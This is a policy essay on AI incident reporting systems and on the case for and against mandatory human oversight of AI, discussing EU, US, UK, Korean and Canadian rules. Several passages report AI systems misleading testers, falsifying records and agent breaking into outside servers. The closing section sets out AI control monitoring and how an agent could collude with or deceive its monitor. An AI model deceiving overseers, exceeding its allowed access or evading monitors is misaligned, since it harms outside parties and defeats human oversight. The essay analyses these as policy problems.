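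The memo also argues that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for AI agents. It favours criteria such as a system's autonomy, where people use it and which tools it can operate. It warns that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, can encourage them to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. METR's discovery of falsified records at OpenAI makes that warning more credible and is a good reason to collect evidence from people outside the company. The memo also calls for common standards for reports and investigations, strict rules on conflicts of interest, and infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

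Some rules already provide for public reporting. New York's reporting mechanism will be open to the public, but only for critical safety incidents, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice should give users and other outsiders clear ways to report incidents, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Neither channel would help the hospital doctor much.

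A system centred on frontier developers would plausibly miss most harm, but nobody can show this because nobody has counted all the harm. However, Tech Policy Press, in an article calling for government risk reviews to include open-weight models, acknowledges that some of the most disturbing examples involved closed models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Public reporting is therefore better as an addition to developers' reports than as a replacement.

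### Who files and who reads the reports

The most detailed design comes from Stanford University. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose "adverse event" reporting, which health agencies have long used to learn about harm from medicines after they go on sale. The agency collects reports in a standard form and looks for patterns, but does not inspect or test products itself.

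The main AI developers would have to report certain events, while ordinary users and businesses that build on the developers' models could report voluntarily. The US system for medical devices similarly requires reports from manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals, and accepts voluntary reports from patients and individual clinicians.

A central office would receive the reports and pass each one to the agency that knows the field. A report of a faulty diagnosis would go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, and a report of a car crash to the road safety regulator. Where an agency already has a reporting system, Gailmard and colleagues would extend it to AI.

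They would start with a narrow list of incidents that must be reported, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, and revise it regularly. Less severe harm would be reported through the voluntary channel. They admit that a narrow list could draw scarce resources towards more speculative harms, although they do not consider existing problems such as bias less important.

They also favour letting outside researchers see the data, whereas the American state laws keep developers' reports secret. All 11 reporting systems they compared give the public some access, even if only to anonymised reports or summaries. Outside researchers could find harms that others miss. In one project, RADAR, academic researchers who investigated cases independently found harmful reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and routine monitoring had missed.

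But people can report an AI incident only if they recognise one, as Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge. The pharmacy's patient may not know that software wrote the label. A national office would have to accept reports from people who suspect that AI was involved, or the law would have to make businesses disclose when they use AI.

### Finding a pattern without knowing how many people use the system

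Suppose the office receives 300 reports of wrong labels. That would be alarming if the software had printed 1,000 labels, but much less so if it had printed 100 million. Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of such usage figures as an unresolved problem.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution, a method for finding groups that suffer more harm than others. Using it requires knowing the make-up of the user population, but not its size or the proportion of harmed people who report.

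Suppose patients over 75 are 10% of the pharmacy chain's customers but file 30% of the reports, three times their share. They may be suffering more errors, or they may simply report errors more readily. If they file at most 1.5 times as many reports per error as the average customer, their risk must be at least twice the average (3 ÷ 1.5). In general:

relative risk ≥ (share of reports ÷ share of users) ÷ *b*

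Here *b* is the most by which the group's reports per harm could exceed the average. The analyst cannot calculate *b* from the reports and has to estimate it or assume a cautious value.

The office would repeat the test for every group each time a report arrived. Checking many groups many times makes false alarms more likely, so the method requires stronger evidence before it flags a group.

Dai and colleagues tried this on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They replayed the 2021 reports in order and tested whether any of 29 groups, defined by age and sex, had more than twice its expected share of reports. They allowed a 10% chance of ever flagging a group wrongly. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, between 22 February and 28 March, depending on the version used. Studies confirmed only later that young men were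 the worst-affected group.

This is impressive, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. The method also detects only unequal harm. If the pharmacy software misread every patient's prescription equally often, no group would stand out, and the office would still need to know how many labels the software had printed.

### Harm that builds up without a single serious event

Some harms might never produce a report that looks serious by itself. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They developed eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and applied them to ten cases. Five cases qualified for a full response, two for an alert, and three for neither.

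The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. They were harder to apply to two cases of accumulated harm. In one, users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might score 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, while millions together reach 4 or 5.

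The other case concerned ChatGPT. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.07% of weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. It is usually impossible to tell from one conversation whether the user would have become ill without the chatbot.

Both cases qualified only because one criterion grouped incidents that shared a root cause. EU rules for banks and other financial firms already require related computer failures to be grouped this way, but California's SB 53 refers to harm from "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together. Gomez and colleagues also report that neither case reached level 4 in any one category of harm, although their criteria required level 4. The outcome must have depended partly on the assessors' judgment, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently.

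Grouping does not fully solve the ChatGPT case, because the harm has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues call this a "standing condition". A rule triggered whenever such harm exists would always apply, but one that required a distinct event might never apply.

They propose "tolerance-based monitoring" instead. Banks expect some fraud, so they compare their losses with a baseline and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI companies could do the same in three steps:

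1. **Agree on categories of harm.** OpenAI measures risk factors for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations. These overlap, but nobody can combine or compare them properly.
2. **Measure continuously.** The companies' current figures come from occasional research studies.
3. **Set the tolerances.** A company would have to report a sudden spike, a sustained rise or the crossing of a fixed limit.

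A regulator might, for instance, require a report if the share of ChatGPT users with these risk factors rose from 0.07% to 0.1%, or increased for three months in a row. These thresholds are invented, and real ones would be hard to choose because reliable baselines need much more data than anyone has now. A baseline can also make existing harm seem normal. If the rate was already too high when measurement began, a company could keep it there and never have a spike or a rise to report, so the fixed limit matters most.

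Tolerance-based monitoring depends on developers because they have the conversation records. But developers rarely learn what happens to users afterwards, and the doctors and families who see a user's illness may never see the conversations. Reports from the public could help a regulator check whether a company's measurements match what is happening to people.

### Proposals for the United States and the United Kingdom

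Dixon and Frase proposed CSET's hybrid system. Journalists and watchdog groups could use its "citizen" channel too, and its designers would consult the communities that biased AI systems harm most.

They consider citizen reports invaluable but insufficient, since nobody can ensure that volunteers notice every incident. They also want one authority to set minimum data requirements for all three channels. In American healthcare, states adopted a national list of serious events in different ways, which made it hard to combine their figures.

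The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, made a similar case. In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane argues that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lacks a central, up-to-date picture of AI failures and should not have to learn about new harms from the news. Individual regulators collect some reports, but they could miss misuse of AI, failures in public services, and harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists.

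Shaffer Shane recommends that the government start by reporting failures in its own use of AI, such as a system that wrongly stops someone's benefits. It would then ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps are, and build a team to monitor and investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot database. Starting with the public sector is sensible because it requires no new powers over private companies, some of which the government lacks. Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, quotes a September 2025 report in which the Centre warned that the government could not properly intervene in an AI crisis.

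### What the existing databases count

Most public records of AI incidents come from the news. Members of the public send media reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors group those about the same event. The AIAAIC Repository, a separate collection, covers controversies as well as incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news stories and publishes AI-generated summaries of them. The OECD has also developed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing incidents consistently across countries.

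The UK government funds the Loss of Control Observatory, which records cases where AI systems appear to deceive users or evade their control. Many of these cases come from users' posts. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) uses such posts to find incidents outside laboratory tests. Common Dreams and Eastern Eye reported the Observatory's counts.

| Collection | Main source | Count |
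|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News reports submitted by the public | 547 incidents by September 2023; incident numbers had reached 1,375 by spring 2026 |
| AIAAIC Repository | News reports submitted by the public | More than 1,100 entries by July 2023 |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Users' public posts | Nearly 700 cases from October 2025 to March 2026; more than 300 in July 2026, almost twice June's number |

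These counts do not measure how dangerous AI is. They can rise because AI causes harm more often, because more people use it, or because journalists and users pay more attention. Counts based on news reports also over-represent dramatic events and events reported in English.

The databases count different things. One entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), covers the Observatory's whole July total, so more than 300 cases appear as one incident. Many entries can also reflect only a few cases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a search of the OECD monitor for cases in the United States where chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search returned eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for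 2024 and three for 2025.

The researchers then used OpenAI's data and other sources to estimate the true number of harmful conversations, which they put at 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations in which users sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about a third. If these estimates are right, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total harm grew. The researchers have only medium confidence in the estimate, which assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's.

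### False reports, unclear causes and the cost of screening

A public reporting system would receive duplicates too. If the form asked for the product, date and place, staff could merge most of them. They would need to merge them before using Dai and colleagues' method, which treats each report as independent.

Deliberately false reports are a bigger threat. The vaccine test allowed for some, but it assumed that no group filed them at more than twice the average rate of all reporting. A company's rivals or critics could exceed that rate with an organised campaign, and AI would make the reports easy to write. Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip without anyone asking it to deceive them. The office could verify some reporters' identities, but employees who feared retaliation might then stay silent.

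It is also often unclear whether AI caused the harm. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) notes that one bad experience does not necessarily indicate a problem with the whole system. Gomez and colleagues' criteria excluded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A national database could keep such cases and label them unconfirmed, in case similar ones appeared later. The office should treat a report as a reason to investigate, not as proof against a company.

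Screening would take money and staff, whereas volunteers and private donations have largely sustained the existing databases. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that a government could start small and expand without massive new spending. But ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users at the end of 2025. If one in 100,000 filed a report each week, the office would receive about 8,500 weekly reports on a single product. Language models could do some of the sorting. In the self-harm research, a model screened entries about as consistently as human assessors, but the researchers checked it on only two questions.

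A national office would also need a separate channel, staffed around the clock, for urgent reports from developers. Otherwise those reports could wait behind thousands of complaints about chatbots, much as OpenAI's warning about the Medicare break-in sat unread in a public inbox.

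## The case for mandatory human oversight and safeguards

Governments receive incident reports after something has gone wrong or nearly has. Supporters of mandatory oversight want the law to apply earlier, by requiring companies and public bodies to give people the authority and means to correct or stop their AI systems.

A hypothetical benefits agency helps 50,000 people a month with their rent. It uses a model to score every claim for signs of fraud and flag the 1,000 most suspicious, and its computers automatically stop those payments. Of the flagged claimants, 300 are cheating and 700 are honest. (All figures are invented.) There are four separate arguments for putting a person in this process, though not all at the same stage.

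### Four reasons to involve a person

The most familiar argument for human oversight is that people catch an AI system's errors. It assumes that the system makes mistakes and that reviewers can recognise them and have the time, information and authority to correct them. Suppose a system flags 1,000 claimants for fraud, of whom 700 are honest and 300 are cheating. An officer checks every flag and clears 80% of the honest claimants and 10% of the cheats. The review lets 560 honest people and 30 cheats keep their rent money, which looks worthwhile.

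Now suppose the agency buys a much better model, and 990 of its 1,000 flags are correct. The same officer would clear eight of the ten honest claimants and 99 of the cheats, so the number of wrong decisions would rise from 10 to 101. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

where *e* is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *w* is the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Only experiments can show what *c* and *w* are for real overseers. The agency might still want the review if it thought that leaving an honest tenant without rent was more than 12 times as bad as paying a cheat. But the argument weakens as the model improves. It does not collapse as soon as the model beats the average official, because a less accurate reviewer can still notice mistakes that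 the model misses.

Another argument is that someone must be answerable. An agency that takes away a person's rent money owes that person an explanation. Software cannot testify to an inquiry, be dismissed or pay compensation. If one company built the model, another supplied the data and the agency chose how many claims to flag, each can blame the others unless the law names someone in advance. A more accurate AI system would not remove this problem, because somebody would still have to answer for the remaining mistakes. A director who chose the model, could withdraw it and had to defend its results would be enough to solve it, without anyone reading individual claims. It would also be fairer to blame that director than a junior officer with one minute per claim.

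The case for a hearing is that a model scores a claimant by comparing her with people who look similar in the data, and she may have an explanation that the data lack, such as a month spent caring for her mother in another town. On this view, fairness requires that she can give her explanation to a person who is able to change the decision. Part of the reason is to catch errors, which matters less as the model becomes more accurate. The other part is how a government should treat people, which matters even if the model is accurate, because telling an honest claimant that it is right 99% of the time does not address her explanation.

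A second AI system could hear a claimant's appeal, perhaps more patiently than an official would. People who would accept this want claimants to have a remedy, but don't insist that a person provide it. If AI becomes good enough at hearing appeals, only those who think people are owed another person's judgment will still have a reason to require a human hearing. Their view seems right when someone could lose a home, but much less obviously right for a parking fine.

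The final argument is that people must be able to stop a system whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. This assumes that testing will miss some failures, that these could do lasting damage before engineers repair the system, and that stopping it limits the damage. Greater accuracy would not undermine this argument either, because accuracy mostly measures performance on familiar cases and the argument concerns rare, unfamiliar ones. Poor task performance was not why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example. The argument requires people who watch the system as a whole and can halt it, but it does not require them to approve each step.

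A law that made an officer approve every flag would therefore rest mainly on error-catching, the justification that better AI does most to undermine.

### Why companies might spend too little on safety

Companies have their own reasons to keep their AI systems under control, so supporters of a mandate have to explain why the law should compel them. The usual explanation is that a company weighs the cost of a safeguard only against the losses it would bear itself. Suppose monitoring an agent properly would cost $1 million a year and prevent $5 million of expected damage, of which $4.5 million would fall on other people. The company would be spending $1 million to save itself $500,000, so it would not buy the monitoring, even though society as a whole would be $4 million better off if it did.

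Economists call this kind of damage an externality. Competition makes the problem worse. A company that pays for monitoring has higher costs or slower releases than its rivals, and customers who cannot tell which product is safer will not pay extra for safety. A mandate puts the same cost on every competitor.

The Hugging Face intrusion fits this argument fairly well, since OpenAI ran its tests without the safeguards of its public products and harmed another company's servers. But concern for reputation also prompts some of the same precautions as a mandate. Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations after its own incidents, though no law required it to.

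The economic argument also supports making companies pay for the harm they cause and letting them choose their own precautions. Rules set in advance are most useful where victims cannot trace the harm to a company, or where the damage could exceed what the company can pay. The benefits agency has no competitors, but it faces a similar imbalance. Its budget benefits when it stops fraud, while the tenant bears the harm from a wrong flag.

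### What the EU's AI Act would require

The AI Act divides responsibilities between the provider that builds a high-risk system and the deployer that uses it. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so the Act would almost certainly cover the fraud model. The agency would be the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to implement. The agency's supplier could no longer deliver only a list of 1,000 names. Officers would need to see which facts raised each score and know which cases the model handles badly, such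 as irregular wages.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency therefore could not give the flags to temporary workers who did not know the benefit rules or had no power to restore a payment. But the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum time per case. At 30 minutes each, 1,000 flags a month would take 500 hours, the work of three to four full-time officers. At five minutes each, one officer could review them all. A regulator might object that five minutes is not "necessary support", but the text does not settle the question.

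Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The supplier could meet this duty with an on-screen notice that 700 of last month's 1,000 flags were mistaken. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In this example, the agency controls most of the context. An officer who must decide 12 cases an hour, and whose manager questions every cleared flag, will tend to agree with the model despite the notice.

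The EU has also relaxed its general rule on staff knowledge. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to take measures to support their learning, but it left the requirement for competent overseers unchanged.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, or decide not to use the system. The agency's officers would need to be able to restore a payment the computers had stopped. Having an officer check the case before the payment stops would be more sensible, but neither article expressly requires that.

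Overseers must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Suppose a faulty wage record makes the model flag 9,000 people overnight. The manager on duty could switch it off, and a safe state would mean that rent payments continued while staff checked claims by hand, since freezing every payment would do more harm than the fault.

Article 26 continues to apply while the system runs. The agency would have to monitor the model, tell claimants it was using it, and suspend it if there was reason to think it endangered health, safety or fundamental rights. If the agency identified a serious incident, it would have to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. The officers who overturn flags would often be the first to see such an incident.

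### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium used such a system to find banned spectators, a guard could not eject somebody based on an alert that a colleague had approved without checking the match separately.

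If two checkers each accepted one false match in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in 100. But because they would be looking at the same two photographs, they would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller.

The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty. For searches of recorded footage, Article 26 keeps a weaker protection, which bars police from relying solely on the system's output to make a decision that legally harms a person.

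### When the European duties start

The postponement of the high-risk rules also covers these duties, so the benefits agency would have until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The Digital Omnibus attributes the postponement to delays in the technical standards and national bodies needed to apply the rules.

The benefits agency might have even longer to comply. Older systems are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. An agency that installed its fraud model in 2026 and made no significant design changes could run it for four years before Articles 14 and 26 applied.

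### The right to a human decision

European claimants already have some protection under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

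The leading ruling on Article 22 is the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how her score worked, SCHUFA explained it only in broad terms, citing trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

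The CJEU held that a credit score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that Article 22 would otherwise have a gap, because the credit agency would not have to explain the score if it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it without knowing how it worked. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains.

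The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on whatever the computer produces. If the benefits agency's officers upheld 98% of flags, a claimant could argue that the score was the real decision. She might not win, because SCHUFA concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, and the court did not say how heavily the decision-maker must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply.

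A national law could also authorise the agency's system. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud monitoring as an example of what such a law might allow. The law would have to give claimants at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the decision. Article 22 would therefore probably let the agency stop payments automatically as long as claimants were guaranteed a human hearing afterwards, by which time a tenant might have missed the rent.

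The European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation after the AI Act's amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Korea, Canada, Colorado and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act than to the GDPR. Businesses that supply "high-impact" AI, in fields such as healthcare, hiring, lending and eligibility for public services, must arrange for people to manage and supervise it. They must also plan for risks, protect users, keep records of their safety measures and, where technically feasible, explain the AI's results. The Act leaves much of the detail of supervision to further government rules and guidance.

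Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to assess how much harm a system could do and place it on one of four levels. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse. If the benefits agency were a Canadian federal department and its model ranked that high, only an officer could decide to stop a payment. This is a sensible way to ration officials' time, although it relies on departments to assess their own systems.

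Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. That law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), lets people request "meaningful human review" of a decision against them that an automated system materially influenced, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

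Colorado's definition of that review requires the reviewer to have authority to change the decision, be trained, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and "not default to the system output". The last requirement is stricter than the European wording in Article 14, which requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to default to it.

The Colorado Attorney General must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August draft would make review a staffed and documented process, with an independent reviewer where feasible. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses will see the final rules only shortly before they apply, and asks for at least 12 months to prepare. By contrast, the graduate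 student Kerry Thornhill, in a comment for Contestability titled *Making review rights usable*, asks for reasons specific to each decision and a record of what the reviewer actually considered. The benefits claimant would need both, since she cannot rebut a suspicion that nobody has explained to her.

However, the Colorado law might not help her. It covers decisions about eligibility for public benefits but excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention". The law would probably cover a model that found her ineligible but might not cover one that flagged her for fraud, although either could leave her unable to pay the rent.

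California's rules for automated decisions start on the same day but treat human involvement differently. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A business covered by the rules must, with some exceptions, let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer. The rules do not cover public benefits.

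| Rule | Whom it binds | When a person must be involved | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | While the system is in use, with power to override and stop it | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make significant decisions about people solely by automated means | Usually when the person asks, after the decision | In force |
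| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Businesses that supply high-impact AI | While the system is in use | In force |
| Canada, federal directive | Federal departments | Before the final decision, at the two highest impact levels | In force |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Organisations that use automated systems in significant decisions | On request after an adverse decision, if commercially reasonable | From 1 January 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it |
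| California, privacy rules | Businesses above certain size or data thresholds | On appeal, unless the business offers an opt-out or an exception applies | From 1 January 2027 |

### Safeguards beside human review

A right to a hearing does nothing to control an agent that takes thousands of steps an hour. Existing laws and official guidance contain five other safeguards, and lawmakers could require any of them for more systems.

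Access limits prevent some harm even when nobody is monitoring the system. The benefits agency could let its model add names to a queue but not stop payments, which would protect tenants more reliably than telling officers to be careful. A working restriction on internet connections would have kept OpenAI's agent from reaching the Australian Medicare portal. The voluntary federal practices already recommend such limits for agents, and the case for making them compulsory rests largely on the economic argument.

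Monitoring means measuring the whole system while it runs. The agency could count how many claims the model flags each night and set an alarm for a sudden jump, which would catch the faulty wage record by morning. A weekly count of the flags that officers overturn could reveal a slower decline in the model's accuracy. Article 26 will require deployers to monitor their systems, though it leaves the method largely to the provider's instructions.

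Logs let an investigator or a claimant reconstruct what happened. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A tenant who challenged a decision after eight months might find that the agency had deleted the evidence. Colorado's three-year minimum for records that show compliance seems better for decisions that people can contest.

Shutdown has to work in practice. The agency would need to rehearse paying 50,000 people without its model, or its managers would hesitate to use the stop button. After switching off an agent, an operator may also have to cancel the passwords it has collected and check whether it left anything running on other machines.

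An outside audit is done by someone who does not depend on the system's success. Illinois will require annual independent audits under its frontier AI law, but that law would not cover the supplier of a benefits model. The EU's AI Act lets providers of most listed high-risk systems, including those for benefits, assess their own compliance. An audit could find problems that case-by-case review would not. If the model flags honest tenants with irregular wages three times as often as other honest tenants, an officer who sees one claim at a time cannot tell, but an auditor with a year of records could.

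## The case against a general human oversight mandate

Some critics of a general human oversight mandate want stricter control of AI and think that requiring a human reviewer makes bad systems look safe. Others want fewer rules and think companies should decide how to control their own systems.

### How a reviewer can make a bad system acceptable

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, argued for stricter control in a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Of the 41 policies he examined, some restricted decisions made without human involvement, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required human input to be "meaningful". Green concluded that all relied on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that the evidence suggests people mostly cannot do this.

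Beyond the wasted money, Green thinks the promise of review does harm because it helps governments justify systems they should not use. The benefits agency's fraud model was wrong about 700 of the 1,000 claimants it flagged. Few ministers would defend letting it stop rent payments by itself. The plan sounds much more reasonable if the agency says an officer checks every case, even if nobody has tested whether the officers notice the mistakes.

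In the 2016 American case *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider computer-generated risk scores when sentencing, partly because the judge kept the final say. The trial judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial program, when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. The program's maker kept its method secret, so Loomis could not check how it had produced the score. The court required written warnings about the program's limits, but not evidence that judges who read them would give the score the right weight.

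Green also argues that oversight policies let agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility. The supplier can say that its software only gives advice, and the agency can say that its officer made the decision.

Supporters of a mandate can reply that poor oversight calls for better standards, such as Colorado's new requirements for reviewers. That is a good answer where reviewers fail because they lack time or power, but not where people cannot do the task even under good conditions. Green's criticism also leaves much of the argument for a hearing intact, because catching errors is only part of the reason to hold one.

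### Taking the blame without having control

A reviewer who cannot prevent a failure may still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

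One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. They reduced the emergency water supply, which made the accident worse. Elish argues that blaming the operators draws attention away from the design of the system that misled them.

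The 2018 death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, is a harder case. A self-driving Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

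The driver was partly to blame, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person to stay alert for hours while the car usually needed no help. Because the car already had a human in the driver's seat, a law that required only that would have given Herzberg no extra protection.

Legislators can reduce this danger by putting the duty on the organisation. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act does this, so a regulator might fine the benefits agency for giving an officer only five minutes per case. The agency might still discipline the officer for the cases she missed, so the law would also need to protect overseers who had no realistic chance of preventing the harm.

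### Testing the oversight before adopting the system

Green instead proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports any human oversight it proposes. The public could then review the agency's justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before using the algorithm.

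The benefits agency could start with old claims whose outcomes it already knows. It could give some officers the claims alone and others the claims with the model's scores, with the same time they would have in practice. Suppose officers decide 12% of the claims wrongly on their own and 15% with the scores (these figures are invented). The model would be making their decisions worse, so the agency could no longer describe its officers as a safeguard against the model's errors. It would have to improve the arrangement or stop using the model.

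This is a better approach than requiring a reviewer and assuming the review will work. But it would be slow, and officials who wanted the software might choose an easy set of claims for the test. Green wrote about governments, which answer to voters. A private company has no equivalent public to approve its plans, so a regulator would have to approve them. An agent can also encounter situations that no test included, so someone would still need the power to stop it.

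Green and supporters of mandates disagree less than they first appear to, because a law could require both human oversight and proof, before a system goes into use, that the oversight works. Green would still object to systems that should not exist, because better reviewers could not fix them.

### What a mandate costs

People who want fewer mandates usually start with the cost. If a company's agents take a million steps a day and a person needs ten seconds to approve each one, the company would need about 2,800 hours of review a day, or roughly 350 people working eight-hour shifts. Waiting for approval would also make agents impractical for some uses. For example, a program that defends a hospital's network may have to block an attacker within seconds, before anyone has read the alert.

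This is a strong argument against making a person approve every step, but few laws require that. The hospital's program could block the attacker at once and let a person reverse the decision later.

Regulation can also deprive people of a more accurate system. Suppose a clinic's doctors miss 20 of every 100 tumours, and an AI system would miss ten. If compulsory review makes the system too expensive, the clinic will keep its old method and miss ten more tumours in every 100 than it would have with the system. Because no AI system was involved, nobody will file an AI incident report about these missed diagnoses, and the regulator will hear only about mistakes made by the systems in use.

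That bias is real, and regulators should take it seriously. Supporters of a mandate can fairly ask for proof that the AI system is better for this clinic's own patients, and they could accept lighter review once the clinic provides it.

The last complaint is that the rules age quickly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Colorado replaced its 2024 law before it took effect. But legislators can write the duty in general terms and let a regulator update the details. For example, a duty to be able to stop a system safely should outlast most rules about how to do it.

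### Automated monitors in place of reviewers

A company could avoid most of the cost of human review by using a second AI system to monitor the first. In *AI Control*, a 2023 paper from the safety group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested a version of this idea on computer code. A weaker, trusted model rated the work of a stronger, untrusted one, and people inspected only the most suspicious results.

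Suppose that 100 of the million daily steps are dangerous. The monitor flags 95 of them and one in every 1,000 harmless steps, which makes about 1,100 alarms a day. At five minutes each, 11 or 12 people could investigate them all, compared with the 350 needed to approve every step. Five dangerous steps would still get through, but people who had to make a decision every ten seconds might well miss more.

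One objection to relying on an AI monitor is that it only moves the question of trust from the agent to the monitor. If a company cannot tell whether its agent is safe, it needs a reason to think it can tell whether the monitor works. Two copies of the same model may miss the same things, and the monitor might even cooperate with the agent. An agent could also deceive the monitor by falsifying the records the monitor reads, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

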